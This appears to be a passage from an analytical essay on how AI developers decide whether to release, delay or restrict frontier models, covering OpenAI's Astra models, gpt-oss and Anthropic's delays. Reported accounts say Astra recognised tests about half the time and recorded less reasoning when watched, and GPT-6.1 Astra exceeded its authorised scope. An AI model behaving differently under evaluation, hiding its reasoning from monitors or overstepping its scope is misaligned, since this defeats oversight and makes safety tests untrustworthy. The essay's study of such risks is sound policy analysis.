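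Some of these risks are smaller for the most capable models, which need expensive hardware and expertise to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to be the main concern. They also list many benefits, such as letting outsiders check the developer's claims, researchers study the parameters directly, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and security teams adapt a model to find flaws in their own systems. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

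They conclude that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts at misuse, while attackers can remove all of an open-weight model's safeguards. With the same capability and number of attempts, the open-weight model then causes ten times as much harm. This ratio is invented, and a real developer would have to estimate it for each type of misuse, since it would differ between, say, a scam that takes a thousand requests and an attack that takes one.

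Tse and colleagues' list omits loss of human control over AI systems and risks to society as a whole because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes either worse than closed release does. They promise to add these risks if evidence appears. For now, this comes close to counting them as zero. It is also hard to reconcile with their point about visibility, because if developers can't observe how people use an open-weight model, the lack of evidence should provide very little reassurance. Z.AI also publishes open-weight models, so stricter rules would burden it, although the framework goes against that interest by calling for lower thresholds.

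Disagreement about open weights is partly about who may decide. In *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), Zvi, a blogger who considers the most capable open-weight models unsafe, discusses a bill in Congress that would set federal safety rules for advanced AI. He reports that some supporters of open models feared a regulator could later change the bill's thresholds and stop open releases. He replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any model. He is right that these aims conflict if an open model could cause a catastrophe. But his argument doesn't show which models could, and a regulator who set the thresholds too low would block models that couldn't, losing their benefits without preventing a catastrophe.

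### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

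The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, they were at most slightly better at biology and did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

In this scenario test of one model, the researchers supposed that a skilled attacker would try to misuse it and asked what would happen, without estimating how likely the attack was. They chose a severe scenario so that they did not have to test many mild ones, since an attacker with less skill and computing power should achieve less. This reasoning fails if the test was not the worst case. It might not have been, because attackers can keep an open-weight model for years and retrain it with methods that did not exist when its developer tested it.

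The test also covered only two kinds of harm, so it did not measure others, such as fraud or harassment. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models again raises the problem of accumulation, because the next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

### The "cannot rule out" decision on GPT-6 Astra

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can respond to uncertainty before, during and after release. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had done so well in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026), a model at this level could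 find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, write code to exploit them, and carry out sophisticated attacks with little or no human help.

OpenAI had measured strong performance in its model Astra but had not established whether the model crossed the threshold for critical cyber capabilities, and it treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.

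OpenAI restricted the model based on the most severe reading its test results allowed, much like a decision maker who judges each option by the least favourable probability in a range. Further evidence supported the precaution, and on September 1 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If the company had counted unknown harms as zero, it would have waited for this proof, and the restrictions would have started more than three weeks later.

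However, the threshold describes what the model can do, not how much harm would follow. A "Critical" rating means that Astra could attack many well-protected systems given the right tools and access. It does not measure how often someone would obtain that access or how much damage the attacks would do. OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards could make the risk acceptable and released the model in September. That decision required evidence about the safeguards and the model's behavior, as well as its hacking skill.

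OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, covers more than cybersecurity. OpenAI and outside testers examined whether people could trick the model into ignoring its rules, whether it obeyed restrictions, and whether it could evade monitoring. OpenAI also simulated using the model for internal coding work to forecast misbehaviour.

Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe. Rodriguez argues that the most important question stayed open. By her account, Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Her account is short and written for a general audience, and the testers may have put their conclusion more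 narrowly.

The formula for studies that find nothing shows how much such recognition weakens a clean result. Suppose a test would reveal dangerous behaviour 90 percent of the time if the model did not recognise it as a test, and never if it did. If the model recognises half of all tests, the chance of detection falls to 45 percent. A clean result then reduces even odds of danger to 11 to 20, instead of 1 to 10. Testers could make up for this by running more tests, but not if the model recognises the same kinds of test every time.

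If Rodriguez is right, OpenAI therefore treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. While it was unsure whether Astra could carry out serious attacks, it acted as if the model might be able to. But when testers were unsure whether the model would behave safely, OpenAI relied on safeguards and went ahead.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November announcement

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, holding it back because of something its tests had found. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

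In a November 30 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, and news reports differed on what he had delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a pause in the release of one model but also reported that its training would start later. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI mentioned only the delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the delays in training and release as one decision, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported them separately.

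The essay itself, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, settles the matter. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", and adds that it had limited the use of one model inside the company. The six weeks apply to something else, the pretraining of the next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. There were four separate measures:

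| Measure | What it applies to | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The next model | To protect model weights from theft and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Paused general release | New frontier models | Filters that detect misuse were not good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | Not fixed in advance |
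| Waiting period | Each model that advances the frontier, before Anthropic uses it to make later models more capable | To take a first step towards limiting AI that improves itself | 14 days |

A model's weights are its parameters, and alignment means making its behaviour fit human intentions and values. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay in pretraining.

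The release pause did not stop all of Anthropic's launches. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, notes that the company released two updated models on November 9, three weeks before the essay, and had already disclosed the training delay on October 26 in the filing for its public share offering. Outsiders cannot check when training was originally due to start or when it actually begins. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

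### Delays based on findings and delays based on gaps

Anthropic paused general release because it found that its misuse filters fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In both cases the developer had a test result and can repeat the test after making changes to see whether the problem remains. But the result doesn't measure how much harm a release would cause. Missing 5 percent of dangerous requests might matter a great deal for attacks on hospitals and very little for spam.

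Companies made other decisions before testing was complete or possible. OpenAI restricted Astra in August before it knew whether the model was over the threshold. Anthropic limited the internal use of a model while still testing it. The delay in pretraining is the clearest case, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic had to use scenario reasoning, preparing for what the next model might be able to do and what would happen if someone stole its weights, though it did not publish a set of scenarios.

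A delay based on a gap needs a rule for when to end it. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The company could have answered this objection by publishing conditions in advance, such as an outside team failing to steal a dummy set of weights within 30 days. But a published condition would also limit how Anthropic could respond to a competitor's launch in December, which fits Mengesha's account of why companies avoid precise triggers.

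Anthropic reports some work towards such conditions. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, writes that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. These numbers measure effort, but without an estimate of how many serious problems remain, they don't show how hard the weights are to steal now.

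### What holding a model back costs

Most published statements about the harm from delay concern harm to the developer. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue.

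How much progress a delay holds back depends on how fast models are improving. The Associated Press reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

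Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, so investors did not react as if the delay would be expensive. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise is weak evidence about the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

A lost lead is a private loss, and a competitor may gain what Anthropic loses. Society's losses are separate, and would include software flaws that security teams did not repair and medical research that started later. An analyst could try to estimate them from how people used earlier models, comparing users who had access with similar users who did not, but the estimates might be small. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says that most business customers don't use the newest models and that developers may profit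 from selling what they already have. If she is right, the public loses little from a short delay, but the delay is also weak evidence that the developer is making a sacrifice.

Even a rough estimate would allow a breakeven calculation. Suppose that, in the invented example, a six-week delay loses six weeks of measured benefits, or about $10.4 million for open-weight release ($90 million × 6/52). Since severe harm would cost $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile if the work done in those weeks lowers the probability of that harm by more than about 1 percentage point, for example from 5 percent to below 4. For staged access, the delay costs $7.5 million and severe harm would cost $100 million, so the probability would have to fall by more than 7.5 points. A developer can therefore have good reason to delay an open-weight release but not a hosted one, even when the same work makes both safer.

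This calculation also reflects an objection that Amodei makes to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the probability depends on what developers do. The expected-value formula can include this if the probability of each state depends on the chosen option:

EV(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × v(a, s)

It is hard to know how much a safeguard changes p. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and asks for a better case that Anthropic can build such systems safely. Without such a case, a developer could justify almost any release by assuming that its safeguards reduce p by enough.

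### Irreversible releases and stolen models

The methods differ in how well they handle irreversible decisions. A plan with monitoring and triggers suits a hosted model, because the developer can limit or withdraw the model when a trigger is met. An open-weight release cannot be undone, so any useful trigger has to come before publication, though the developer can still learn from a period of staged access first. Severe scenarios like those in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests are also more valuable for open-weight releases, because the developer has to prepare for everything people may later do with the model.

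Hosting a model does not make the decision fully reversible. A developer that withdraws a model can't undo harm that has already happened, and a thief who copies the weights can do whatever an open-weight release would have allowed. If *t* is the probability of theft, and a stolen model does as much harm as a published one, staged access prevents only a share 1 − *t* of the harm that it otherwise would. The breakeven probability of severe harm becomes:

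p* = 25 / (900 × (1 − t))

It rises from 2.8 percent with no theft to 3.1 percent with a 10 percent chance of theft and 5.6 percent with a 50 percent chance. Better security therefore makes staged access more attractive, which supports Anthropic's decision to use part of its delay to protect model weights. The same calculation could apply to the harm from any model that a developer keeps entirely to itself.

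### Deciding in weeks without an agreed model

OpenAI had just over three weeks between its August statement and its decision that Astra was Critical. That is enough time to do a breakeven calculation, write a few narrative scenarios or interview a dozen people who might be harmed, but probably not to build and check a new RDM model. A developer could build an RDM model between releases and reuse it, changing only the inputs that describe the new AI model.

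Researchers still disagree about what such a model should contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus about advanced AI systems, because the technology changes so quickly. It describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. These problems affect every decision method, though not equally. Expected-value analysts need one accepted model of how a release leads to its consequences, or weights for several competing models. RDM analysts can run the competing models side by side and see whether they favour different options.

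Developers can start from the four factors that Tse and colleagues propose for judging a release: the AI model's capabilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society can withstand an attack. An analyst could turn these factors into ranges for an RDM model. Even if the ranges rested on expert judgment at first, the RDM model could show which factor matters most, so the developer would know what to measure before the next release.

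Ziosi and colleagues also explain why standard risk management may give a different answer from cost-benefit analysis. In standard risk management, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, compares the risk with them, and reduces it until it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to an international safety standard because their main aim is to protect people. That standard defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A more general standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, a definition that includes opportunities.

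If an organisation defines risk only in terms of harm, its risk measurements leave out the benefits of a release, so it has to consider them when deciding how much risk is acceptable. If it ignores them there too, it makes the opposite error to counting unknown harms as zero, and could withhold a model that would prevent far more harm than it causes. A cost-benefit analyst would notice this error if the benefits were quantified, while a safety engineer would more readily notice a potential catastrophe that had not been quantified. Developers can use both approaches by ruling out options that exceed a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, then comparing the costs and benefits of the rest. But applying the limit requires an estimate of probability, or a rule for what to do without one.

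### Competitors who may release first

A developer that holds back a model may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar one. If a competitor will do so with probability *r* whatever the developer does, and the harm then happens anyway, the developer prevents harm only in the remaining cases. The breakeven formula is therefore the same as for theft, with *r* in place of *t*. If *r* is 90 percent, staged access is better only when the probability of severe harm is above about 28 percent, ten times the original threshold. The choice then depends more on the forecast of competitors' behavior than on the developer's measurements of its own model.

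This gives every developer reason to expect its competitors to go ahead. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If several companies have rules like this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

The formula also assumes that the developer cannot influence *r*. But Amodei argues that responsible practices at one company spread to others, partly because employees and customers prefer them, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Zvi replies that a company at the front also encourages the others to race. Either effect could be larger. In RDM, an analyst can treat the competitor's reaction as uncertain and test an option in futures where restraint spreads, where it makes no difference, and where a competitor takes the lead. An option that is acceptable only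 if everyone follows would fail in many of these futures.

Governments could reduce the problem by applying the same rule to every developer. Amodei wants Congress to allow regulators to block releases, and in some cases training, when the risks are unacceptable. Zvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that they would bind a company determined to evade them. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because it would help China catch up, while China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for one as fearmongering. Whether or not a particular model is dangerous, their opposition makes it less likely that any limit would cover every developer who could build it.

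### Who gains and who bears the risk

When an analysis combines all gains and losses into a single total, the developer's revenue from a release can offset losses to other people, such as a hospital's patients. Tse and colleagues count spreading power beyond a few large companies and countries as one of the main benefits of open-weight release, but this benefit has no market price. Two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about publishing it because one cares a great deal about concentrated power and the other fears attacks on hospitals.

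Multicriteria mapping would show such a disagreement, but it provides no way to decide whose weights should count. In the decisions described here, the developers made that judgment themselves, although OpenAI planned to bring in outside testers and Anthropic has given evaluators what it calls employee-like access. These outsiders can check what a model does and whether the company follows its own rules, but they can't say how much each kind of loss would matter to the people who would suffer it.
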